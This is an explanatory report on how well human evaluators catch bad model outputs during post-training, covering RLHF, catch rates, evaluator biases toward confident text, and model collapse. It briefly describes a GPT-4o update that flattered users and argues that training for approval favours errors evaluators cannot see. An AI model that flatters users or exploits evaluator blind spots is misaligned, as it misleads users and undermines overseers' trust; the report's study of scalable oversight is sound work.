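# Can human evaluators filter out bad AI outputs during training, and can they keep pace as models improve?

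## What does it mean for human evaluators to filter a model's outputs, and where in training does it happen?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web pages is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that has only been pretrained often makes up facts or ignores the request, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training.

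Much of the material for post-training is text that models wrote and people judged. An evaluator, also called a rater, labeler or annotator, filters this text by reading an output and deciding, in effect, whether the next version of the model should write more like it or less. An output is bad if it is wrong, harmful or otherwise below the standard for the task, whether or not anyone notices.

### Where people judge outputs

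Developers increasingly chain several stages of post-training into long pipelines. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, reinforcement learning, supervision of reasoning steps, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Human judgement can enter at four points: when developers choose examples for fine-tuning, and when evaluators compare whole answers, mark single steps of reasoning, or read samples from a model still in training.

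Supervised fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model in the same way, but on a small set of chosen prompts, each paired with a response worth imitating. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to write such responses by hand. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the resulting set, which covered about 13,000 prompts, produced the starting point for InstructGPT. Models now supply many of the examples themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses from people or from existing models, and Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes an open model whose makers distilled most of their recipes from other leading models. When a model supplies the candidates, evaluators select responses instead of writing them. In rejection sampling, the model writes several outputs for each prompt and developers train only on those that pass a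 filter. A program can also do the filtering. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on mathematics solutions that had reached the correct final answer, which a program can check.

Evaluators came to compare whole answers because of a practical difficulty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to score texts consistently on an absolute scale, and that choosing the best text was almost as useful for training. For InstructGPT, evaluators ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The team then trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which output the evaluators would prefer, and used its scores for reinforcement learning: the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training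 algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The 31,000 prompts in the last stage had no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the evaluators. Preference data are still used. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the materials for reinforcement learning, though such preferences can come from models as well as people.

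Some teams have people check each step of a model's reasoning, because an answer can be right for the wrong reasons. Lightman and colleagues asked evaluators to label each step of mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but misleading step. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Evaluators mostly saw solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model had rated highly, because obvious mistakes would have taught the reward model little. Training used only the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers alone.

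Later projects divided the work between humans and models differently. In *ToolComp* (2025), evaluators corrected each faulty step before the model could continue from it. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model marked the steps. The researchers then audited a sample of 50 reasoning trajectories and agreed with 84% of the model's labels.

The model also changes while evaluators are judging it. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize articles. In some runs, evaluators kept judging fresh samples from the current version of the model. Training paused whenever labels fell behind schedule, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. The fresh labels seemed to help with summaries but made little difference to style. Collecting them was difficult, though, because evaluators had to return them within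 about half an hour. The team also often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had ended, when some of the poor labels had already affected the reward model. They recommend working in batches instead, training on one set of labels before collecting the next on samples from the improved model.

"Intermediate output" can therefore mean a complete answer from an unfinished model, such as a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights partway through training) or a model from an earlier training round. It can also mean part of an answer, such as the third line of a proof. Evaluators can check one kind without checking the other. An evaluator who compares two finished answers from a checkpoint may never look at how the model reached them. Lightman and colleagues' evaluators examined reasoning line by line, but all the solutions came from a single fixed model, so they were not checking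 how outputs changed during training.

### Deleting an output and scoring it low

Deleting a bad output and giving it a low score both count as filtering, but they affect the model differently. If developers delete a bad example from a fine-tuning set, the model never trains on it, so it learns neither to imitate the example nor to avoid it. In reinforcement learning, the bad output is kept and given a low score, and the update makes similar outputs less likely. Direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model, also keeps the rejected text. *WildTrace* (2026) describes each training item as a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

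Scoring therefore makes some use of bad outputs, but a preference is only relative. Ziegler and colleagues reported that evaluators often had to choose among samples that all had some deficiency. The least deficient of four poor summaries still wins its comparison, so a preference label can reward an output that a strict reader would have rejected, even as it discourages worse ones.

### Error rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate

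In the simpler case, where an evaluator accepts or rejects each output, three numbers describe the filter. The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are bad before filtering. The catch rate, c, is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator rejects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good outputs that the evaluator rejects. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 100 outputs, with p at 20%, c at 75% and f at 10%.

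| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Of the 77 outputs that pass, 5 are bad, or about 6.5%. The filter has cut the share of bad outputs by about two thirds, but it has also removed eight good ones. In general, the bad share after filtering is p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The catch rate c means little without the false-alarm rate, because an evaluator who rejects every output has a perfect catch rate but leaves nothing to train on. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because someone must know which outputs were bad independently of the evaluator's verdict.

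### A correct label that made the model worse

In one of the 2019 GPT-2 experiments, rejection had the opposite of its intended effect, a possibility the table leaves out. The model continued an excerpt from a book, and evaluators chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, however cheerful it was.

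During the run, the training program was supposed to maximize r − βK, where r is the reward model's score, K measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the original GPT-2, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the text natural, since a model trained on the score alone soon produces gibberish. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, and somebody would probably have noticed the fault quickly. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The outcome is consistent with two reversals. Reversing the whole expression gives −r + βK, which rewards the model for abandoning normal language, and reversing the penalty again gives −r − βK. The model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it toward the lowest possible score.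 It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even from innocent prompts.

The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested adapting the Andon cord from Toyota's factories so that any evaluator could stop a run that had gone wrong. Neither the paper nor the blog post records whether evaluators were reading samples from this run. If they were, rejecting bad samples would not have helped, even with a catch rate of 100%, because the program was rewarding the samples they rejected. More accurate labels would, if anything, have led the model to the forbidden text more efficiently. A correct label protects a model only if training acts on it in the right direction, and if someone has the authority to halt training when it does not.

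People can also overrule a correct judgement without any bug. In April 2025, some expert testers at OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the formal evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI now has a stronger safeguard, at least for serious security alarms in training runs that involve tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page staff, whom the company expects to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

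### The argument for human filtering, and the argument against

The argument for relying on evaluators is that developers choose what a model learns from, so a model's bad outputs harm the next model only if they enter training marked as good. If evaluators reject most bad outputs in each round, each new model learns from better material than the last, so even an imperfect filter is useful. InstructGPT offers some support for this. Evaluators preferred its largest version to GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Most of these evaluators came from the group whose preferences had trained the model, which could have inflated the result, but Ouyang and colleagues found that evaluators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT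 about as often.

Those results are consistent with the opposing argument, which is that models write more than people can read and that, as models improve, their remaining errors become rarer and harder to see. Volume was already a problem in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human judgements for training runs of 2 million episodes (one prompt and one response each), or roughly one judgement for every 33 episodes.

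In the forum post *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) imagined a model that repeatedly writes short stories and trains on them. The post predicts that without a filter, the model would get modestly better at stories and worse at unrelated tasks, because the new training data would be about as good as what it could already write. With a filter that keeps only the good stories, the model could improve, and for a while each improvement would lead to more, since a better writer produces more stories worth keeping. The gains would level off once every story looked equally good to the filter, because selection would no longer favour the better ones. If people are the filter, the limit is their ability to tell a very good story from an excellent one. harsimony offered this as a conjecture and was "pretty uncertain" of it.

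In the comments, the writer gwern objected that the source of new information matters more than the quality of the filter. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has no filter in the ordinary sense, yet it can keep improving because the rules of the game generate endless new evidence. A model can also gain from training on unfiltered model-written text if the training brings out an ability it already had, but gwern thought this mostly works only once. harsimony replied that the opponent in self-play is a filter well matched to the player, whereas a player who faces only random moves soon wins every game and has nothing more to learn from the results. gwern answered that this depends on the learning algorithm, since some algorithms learn from each move without waiting for the result.

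The objection is strong for tasks like Go, where the rules determine who won, but much weaker for a short story, medical advice or a summary of a long report. No simulator can measure whether these are good, so new information about their quality has to come largely from readers. The ceiling in harsimony's post looks hard to avoid for these tasks, though harsimony leaves open how high it is and whether evaluators can raise it with help.

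Whether people can keep pace with improving models depends on whether the remaining errors are too rare to find, too hard to recognize, selected to look right, or too numerous to read. When errors are rare, p (the share of outputs that are bad) is low, and an evaluator may have to read hundreds of good outputs for each bad one. Difficulty lowers c (the chance that an evaluator catches a bad output), because the model may be working at or beyond the limits of the evaluator's knowledge. Selection also lowers c, because training that rewards human approval rewards whatever wins approval, deserved or not, so the errors that survive may be the ones evaluators are worst at seeing. Volume doesn't change c for the outputs that somebody reads, but it reduces c to zero for the rest. An evaluator who catches 75% of the bad outputs they read, but reads only one output in a hundred, directly removes less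 than 1% of all bad outputs. Hiring more evaluators would help with volume, but not with errors that none of them can recognize.

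## How many bad outputs do human evaluators catch?

Early RLHF projects reported how often their evaluators agreed with each other, which is easier to measure than how many bad outputs they caught. Ouyang and colleagues found that the evaluators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Agreement was lower for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on about 320 samples, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

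A catch rate is hard to derive from these figures. Suppose each evaluator picks the better of two outputs with probability a, and evaluators make mistakes independently. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 72.6% would then mean that a is either about 84% or about 16%, because evaluators who are usually wrong can agree just as often as evaluators who are usually right.

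Evaluators also often make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only helpful and honest responses, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. When two evaluators both prefer the response with the dead link, their agreement goes up even though a bad output has passed as good. Disagreement can also occur when neither evaluator has missed an error, since two people may rank two acceptable answers differently.

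To measure catch rates directly, researchers have either planted errors themselves or had a more careful reader go over the same outputs again.

### Planted errors in an AI judge's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve experts, all with a university degree and teaching experience, scored 12 videos on ten criteria by themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. Their analysis included 26 of these planted errors, which they had checked could be detected from the video alone. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed its scores. The protocol has no stated time limit.

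The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's sound scores. They did better with larger errors, catching 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also caught a larger share of undeserved praise (51%) than of undeserved criticism (40%). If 20% of a model's outputs were bad, a filter that caught 44% of them and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones would modestly reduce the bad share, to 13.5% of the outputs that passed.

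Some features of the study probably helped the experts. They had been warned, they had already watched and scored each video, and the researchers had originally altered more than a quarter of the scores. Evaluators may be less attentive when bad outputs are rarer. But a score for pacing is partly a matter of opinion. The experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some apparent misses may be differences of opinion about what a video deserved.

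The experts could also revise their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad AI score without changing their own. This may often be sensible, because an expert who thinks the AI's score is wrong has no reason to move towards it. But a team that recorded only revisions would have learned almost nothing about which AI scores were wrong, whereas the experts' stated disagreement was fairly informative.

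### Agent runs that people had passed

Computer-use agents are models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in websites and other software. To judge one, an evaluator has to review a long series of screenshots, and the evidence of failure may appear in only one.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rechecked runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs labeled by experts who had agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. One expert on the new team re-examined 30 high-quality runs that the original annotators had passed and judged 8 of them failures. In one of these, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

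The 27% figure is the share of accepted runs that were bad, so we can't calculate the share of bad runs that the original annotators caught without knowing how often the agents failed. If the annotators never rejected a good run, they caught about 64% of failures if half of all runs failed, and about 91% if 80% failed. Even evaluators who are very good at catching failures can pass a worrying number of them when agents fail often.

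The sample is also small: with 8 failures out of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. A single expert applied the new team's own guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight, though the phone screenshot looks like an oversight.

A second experiment by Rosset and colleagues suggests that such oversights are common. Outside annotators practiced on ten runs with known answers and then judged 106 new ones, with at least two people judging each. They disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded on 22 runs. After seeing an automatic verifier's verdicts and reasons, they changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly all from success to failure because they had missed a failure the verifier had identified. Some annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier, but the direction of the changes suggests that they tended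 to overlook failures rather than make random mistakes.

### Confident wording

The lowest catch rates in this literature are for factual errors in confident prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers checked the outputs for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

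| Style of output | Crowdworkers reported factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in | Catch rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The catch rates in the last column are upper bounds, apart from the uncertainty of a small sample, because they are calculated as if every output the crowdworkers flagged contained an error. The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, even though those outputs contained the most.

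The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt, sometimes a whole news article, and check both responses for seven kinds of error.

A preference label may not reflect even the errors that people notice. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark errors and a different group to give the same outputs an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less. Since RLHF usually relies on an overall preference, evaluators can prefer an answer despite an error that a fact-checker would have reported.

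Later studies had similar results. Wu and Aji wrote deliberately flawed answers and found that human evaluators consistently rewarded the polished ones, often overlooking their factual mistakes, according to a summary in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025). In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels saying whether a person or an AI wrote an argument also biased people's judgements of its logic, more than they biased language models' judgements.

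However, *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges penalized expressions of uncertainty but people did not. Hosking and colleagues' cautious outputs did receive the lowest quality ratings, possibly because of their extreme instruction, which told the model to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic. People may accept an ordinary "probably" but dislike an answer that apologizes throughout.

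### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Few of these studies changed one condition while keeping the others fixed, so the evidence on causes comes mostly from comparing different studies. Expertise matters when people can't see an error without it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts of hospital discharge notes. The audit found one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

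Evaluators need time to make use of sources. Clinical documentation offers better conditions than most crowdwork, since a clinician who was in the room knows what happened. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In separate simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, longer than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent on two outputs, and the clinicians were working in their own field.

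Most people who read AI output do not check it against a source every time. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes, but only 25% mentioned comparing them with other sources. Some skipped checking because they were using AI to save time. Others checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the results. These were ordinary users describing their own habits, whereas paid evaluators have instructions and may face penalties for careless work. But 11% checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and that habit would be a problem for paid evaluators too. As Kelley and colleagues point out, it lets through the errors that are hard to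 spot.

Clear criteria help by directing evaluators' attention. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to look for particular errors before giving an overall score, those errors affected the score more. Criteria also settle some disagreements about what counts as bad. Rosset and colleagues' annotators agreed more about whether an agent had reached its goal than about whether it had gone about the task well, probably because the goal was something definite to check. But criteria don't help evaluators catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognize. Hosking and colleagues explicitly told crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the factual errors.

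There is little evidence on how pay affects catch rates. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work on a platform where they could pay by the hour than on one that paid per task, but they did not measure catch rates on either. The workers on the per-task platform produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. Payment per task probably discourages slow checks, such as opening every link, because evaluators earn nothing for the extra time. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but the developer gets fewer labels for the same money.

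### When a second evaluator helps

Having more people read each output can raise a low catch rate. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on whether they miss the same bad outputs. The table is based on the rates for Dong and colleagues' experts (44% caught, 10% false alarms) and on the assumption that 20% of outputs are bad.

| Arrangement | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Bad share of what passes |
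|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 44% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Two with unrelated mistakes, either can reject | 69% | 19% | 8.8% |
| Two with unrelated mistakes, both must reject | 19% | 1% | 16.9% |
| Three with unrelated mistakes, majority decides | 41% | 3% | 13.2% |
| Two with the same blind spots, either can reject | 49% | 19% | 13.5% |

If either of two evaluators can reject an output, a bad one passes only when both miss it, so the catch rate is 1 − (1 − c)², or 1 − 0.56² = 69%. The false alarm rate rises in the same way, to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the second evaluator removes about 49 more bad ones and 72 more good ones. That trade-off may be acceptable when good outputs are easy to generate, but it gets worse as bad outputs become rarer.

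Majority voting is a common way to settle disagreements, but here it slightly lowers the catch rate. When most evaluators miss an error, the one who notices it is usually outvoted, so voting is a poor way to find subtle errors. It removes most of the false alarms, which makes it better suited to cases where evaluators make only occasional mistakes.

The last row assumes that the evaluators share a blind spot. Half of the bad outputs contain errors that neither evaluator can recognize, and each evaluator catches 88% of the rest. Each still catches 44% overall, so their individual records look the same as in the earlier case. But the first evaluator has already caught most of the errors that the second can recognize, so adding the second raises the catch rate only to 49%. No number of similar evaluators could raise it above 50%. The bad share of what passes stays at 13.5%, because the second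 evaluator rejects about 9% of the bad outputs that the first one passed and 10% of the good ones. In general, adding a second evaluator who can reject outputs lowers the bad share only if that evaluator rejects a larger share of the remaining bad outputs than of the remaining good ones.

Dong and colleagues found a real blind spot of this kind. The narration of one biology video placed DNA replication in prophase I, an early stage of meiosis, but replication happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. A thirteenth expert with a similar background would probably have accepted the explanation too, but a cell biologist might have caught the error.

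A varied group of reviewers can catch more errors than its best member. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 of the errors, and the systems together found 93, because they missed only some of the same errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many more of them pooling the reviews would produce. The result is a reason to recruit human evaluators with different training, or to give each of them a different thing to check.

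### Which bad outputs people catch

People are good at noticing when an answer doesn't do what the prompt asked. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a genuine answer beside an answer to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated the genuine one higher more than 97% of the time. They also agreed closely on whether a model had refused to answer, and least on whether it had made a factual error. Factual errors are harder to spot because a reader can't tell from the text alone that a date, for example, is wrong.

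A poor first impression can also make evaluators report errors that aren't there. The crowdworkers marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often than normal ones, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion of a response early on, which then influences how they judge each error.

Evaluators can catch small factual errors when they know the subject and the correct details. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often corrected names, medication doses and details of tests. Whether evaluators catch bad reasoning may depend on the type of fallacy. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* tended to give low marks for logic to slippery-slope arguments and appeals to the majority, but higher marks to hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, which are equally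 fallacious.

Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because nothing on the page is wrong. An evaluator has to know what a complete answer would contain, and even experts may not agree on that. The audit of hospital drafts found six omissions, but when the same six physicians wrote notes for those cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety. In Litvak's experiment, the researcher deliberately removed information known to belong in the text, and all seven errors that no system found were omissions.

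## What does imperfect filtering do to a model trained on what passes?

An evaluator who misses more than half of the bad outputs can still improve a training set, provided they reject bad outputs more often than good ones. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of bad outputs for each good one. If a share p of the outputs is bad, the odds are p/(1 − p). Filtering keeps a fraction 1 − c of the bad outputs and 1 − f of the good ones, so:

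odds after filtering = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/(1 − f)

Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are bad, and the evaluators do as well as Dong and colleagues' experts, who caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of sound scores. Out of 1,000 outputs, 168 of the 300 bad ones pass, along with 630 of the 700 good ones, so about 21% of the accepted outputs are bad. Filtering multiplies the odds that an output is bad by 0.56/0.90, or 0.62. Evaluators who rejected outputs at random would leave those odds unchanged, because they would reject good and bad outputs at the same rate, and would only make the training set smaller.

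### Repeating the filter

If the next model reproduces exactly what the evaluators accepted, and the evaluators filter its outputs at the same rates, each round again multiplies the odds that an accepted output is bad by 0.62. After five rounds, about 4% of the accepted outputs are bad.

If evaluators never catch a type of error, repeated rounds instead make it more common. With c at 0 and f at 10%, each round multiplies the odds of the error by 1/0.90, or 1.11, so an error that starts in 1% of outputs reaches about 1.7% after five rounds. Its share rises only because evaluators discard a tenth of the good outputs each round.

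Most models would make both kinds of error. The next table starts with 29% ordinary errors, which evaluators catch 44% of the time, and 1% errors that nobody recognizes.

| Rounds of filtering | Ordinary errors | Unrecognized errors | Share of remaining bad outputs that evaluators would catch next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% | 41% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 4% |

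The filter greatly reduces the share of bad outputs at first. That share reaches a low of about 4.1% after eight rounds and then starts to rise, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones that evaluators can't see. The evaluators' overall catch rate also falls sharply, even though they are as careful as before.

These idealised figures all assume that each model copies the accepted outputs in exactly the right proportions, makes no new kinds of error and trains on nothing else, and that evaluators' rates for each kind of error never change.

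### Model collapse

Even without evaluators, a model doesn't copy its predecessor exactly, because it learns from a limited sample of the predecessor's outputs. If one output in 1,000 describes a rare disease, for example, a batch of 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on a batch that omits the disease may never mention it, and then no later model in the chain can learn about it from its predecessor.

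Researchers call the cumulative loss "model collapse". The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes the result, indiscriminate training on model-written data erases the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rarest content. Collapse can be hard to notice from reading a model's output. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models kept writing grammatical, confident text long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall.

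The main reply is that collapse depends on throwing away the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reported that a chain of models avoids collapse if each round adds model-written data to the real data instead of replacing it. The rare disease then stays in the training set no matter how many model-written batches omit it. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), numerous studies have since found that the error stays bounded when data accumulates this way. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses arguing that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

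Myakala and colleagues object that developers can keep real data only if they can tell it apart from model-written data. This is a serious problem for text collected from the web, but a smaller one for post-training, where developers usually know which text their own models wrote.

Trusted data can also reduce errors that no evaluator recognizes. In the arithmetic above, suppose a share w of each training set is human-written text without the unrecognized error. Each round then multiplies the error's share by roughly (1 − w)/(1 − f) while it remains rare. That share shrinks when w is larger than f, so with a false-alarm rate of 10%, slightly more than 10% clean text would be enough to stop its growth. But if the human writers make the same mistake, the model will keep it.

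### How good a filter has to be

Keeping real data prevents some damage, but developers filter because they want the next model to be better. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Beyond Model Collapse* when an imperfect filter is good enough to achieve this in a simple case. One model sorts items into two classes and mislabels a share p of them. A verifier, which is whatever decides which labels pass, keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. A second model then learns from the labels that remain. In this report's terms, φ is 1 − f and ψ is 1 − c.

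With unlimited data, the second model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below a breakdown point:

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ) = (1 − f)/[(1 − f) + (1 − c)]

If p, the share of bad outputs before filtering, is above the breakdown point p*, the second model learns the exact opposite of the truth. The breakdown point is 50% without a filter, 100% with a perfect one, and about 62% with evaluators who catch 44% of bad outputs (c) and wrongly reject 10% of good ones (f).

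The formula follows from the odds of a wrong label after filtering, which are below 1 exactly when p is below p*. Correct labels then outnumber wrong ones among those accepted. With two classes and errors scattered at random, a majority of correct labels is enough, because with unlimited data they outweigh the wrong ones.

This is far more optimistic than the earlier arithmetic, in which a model trained on a set with 21% bad outputs reproduced all of them. Here, the model would learn to make no errors. The results differ because the two calculations make different assumptions about the errors. Random slips can average out, but a misconception that appears in every answer on a topic can't, because the training set has no correct answers on that topic to outweigh it.

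Feng and colleagues then tried a harder task. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 examples of finding the eigenvalues of a matrix, a linear algebra calculation. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the truth only 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most likely was that accurate only 19.2% of the time. The model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it, so an outside verifier could help by choosing among the candidates.

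They next trained new models on the first model's answers, using verifiers that kept every accurate answer and a set fraction of inaccurate ones. Without any verification, 10 million examples, 50 times the original amount of data, produced a model worse than the first. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the first model when p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to rejecting about 46% of inaccurate answers.

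If the original model was accurate 20% of the time, about 68% of the answers that this break-even verifier accepted were still inaccurate. A model that copied those answers exactly would have been wrong 68% of the time, but the new model did no better than the original, which was wrong 80% of the time. Retraining apparently reduced accuracy somewhat, and the filter had to offset that loss before it produced any gain. The comparison is rough because an "inaccurate" answer might miss the 1% limit narrowly and still be useful for training.

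A third experiment used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, to summarize news. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, had it summarize all the articles, and retrained it on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. The resulting model did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. But both the selection and the final test used word overlap, which may have inflated the result, and word overlap doesn't show whether a summary is true.

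Selection by Llama-3 gave results about as poor as random selection, even though the team's fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Llama-2 got better results by selecting from its own summaries. A strong writer is therefore not automatically a good verifier, and choosing human evaluators by writing ability alone would be risky. Their usefulness depends on whether they reject this particular model's bad outputs more often than its good ones.

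### Training toward what curators prefer

Evaluators often pick a favourite instead of accepting or rejecting each output. Image generators such as Midjourney offer users four pictures, and the ones users enlarge have ended up in public datasets. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of selection. A model generates K candidates, and a person picks one of them. The probability of picking candidate x is proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much the person likes x. The next model trains on the picks.

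When K is large, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^(r(x)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(t·r(x)). The odds formula describes the same process with only two grades of output, where (1 − c)/(1 − f) measures how strongly evaluators prefer good outputs to bad ones.

Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of such curation are equivalent to RLHF in which the penalty for drifting from the original model has weight β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking favourites therefore have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1, a tenth of the weight for one round. This happens even if nobody trains a reward model or intends to optimize anything.

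The average of e^r rises in each round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r)/e^r\*

Here Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r across the model's outputs, and r\* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The gains depend on variation in reward, which selection reduces, so they stop when all the outputs have the same reward. This is a proof, under ideal conditions, of the levelling off that harsimony predicted for a model that trains on its own best stories. In the limit the model produces only the outputs its curators like most, which are the best outputs only if the curators' preferences are right.

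The team illustrated the result with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 chosen by a simulated curator. When the curator preferred airplanes, the model soon generated almost nothing else. Another curator rewarded any image that a classifier could identify confidently, without deliberately favouring a class. The number of images in each class still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Human evaluators who reward clear, confident answers might similarly push a model away from subjects where the correct answer is complicated.

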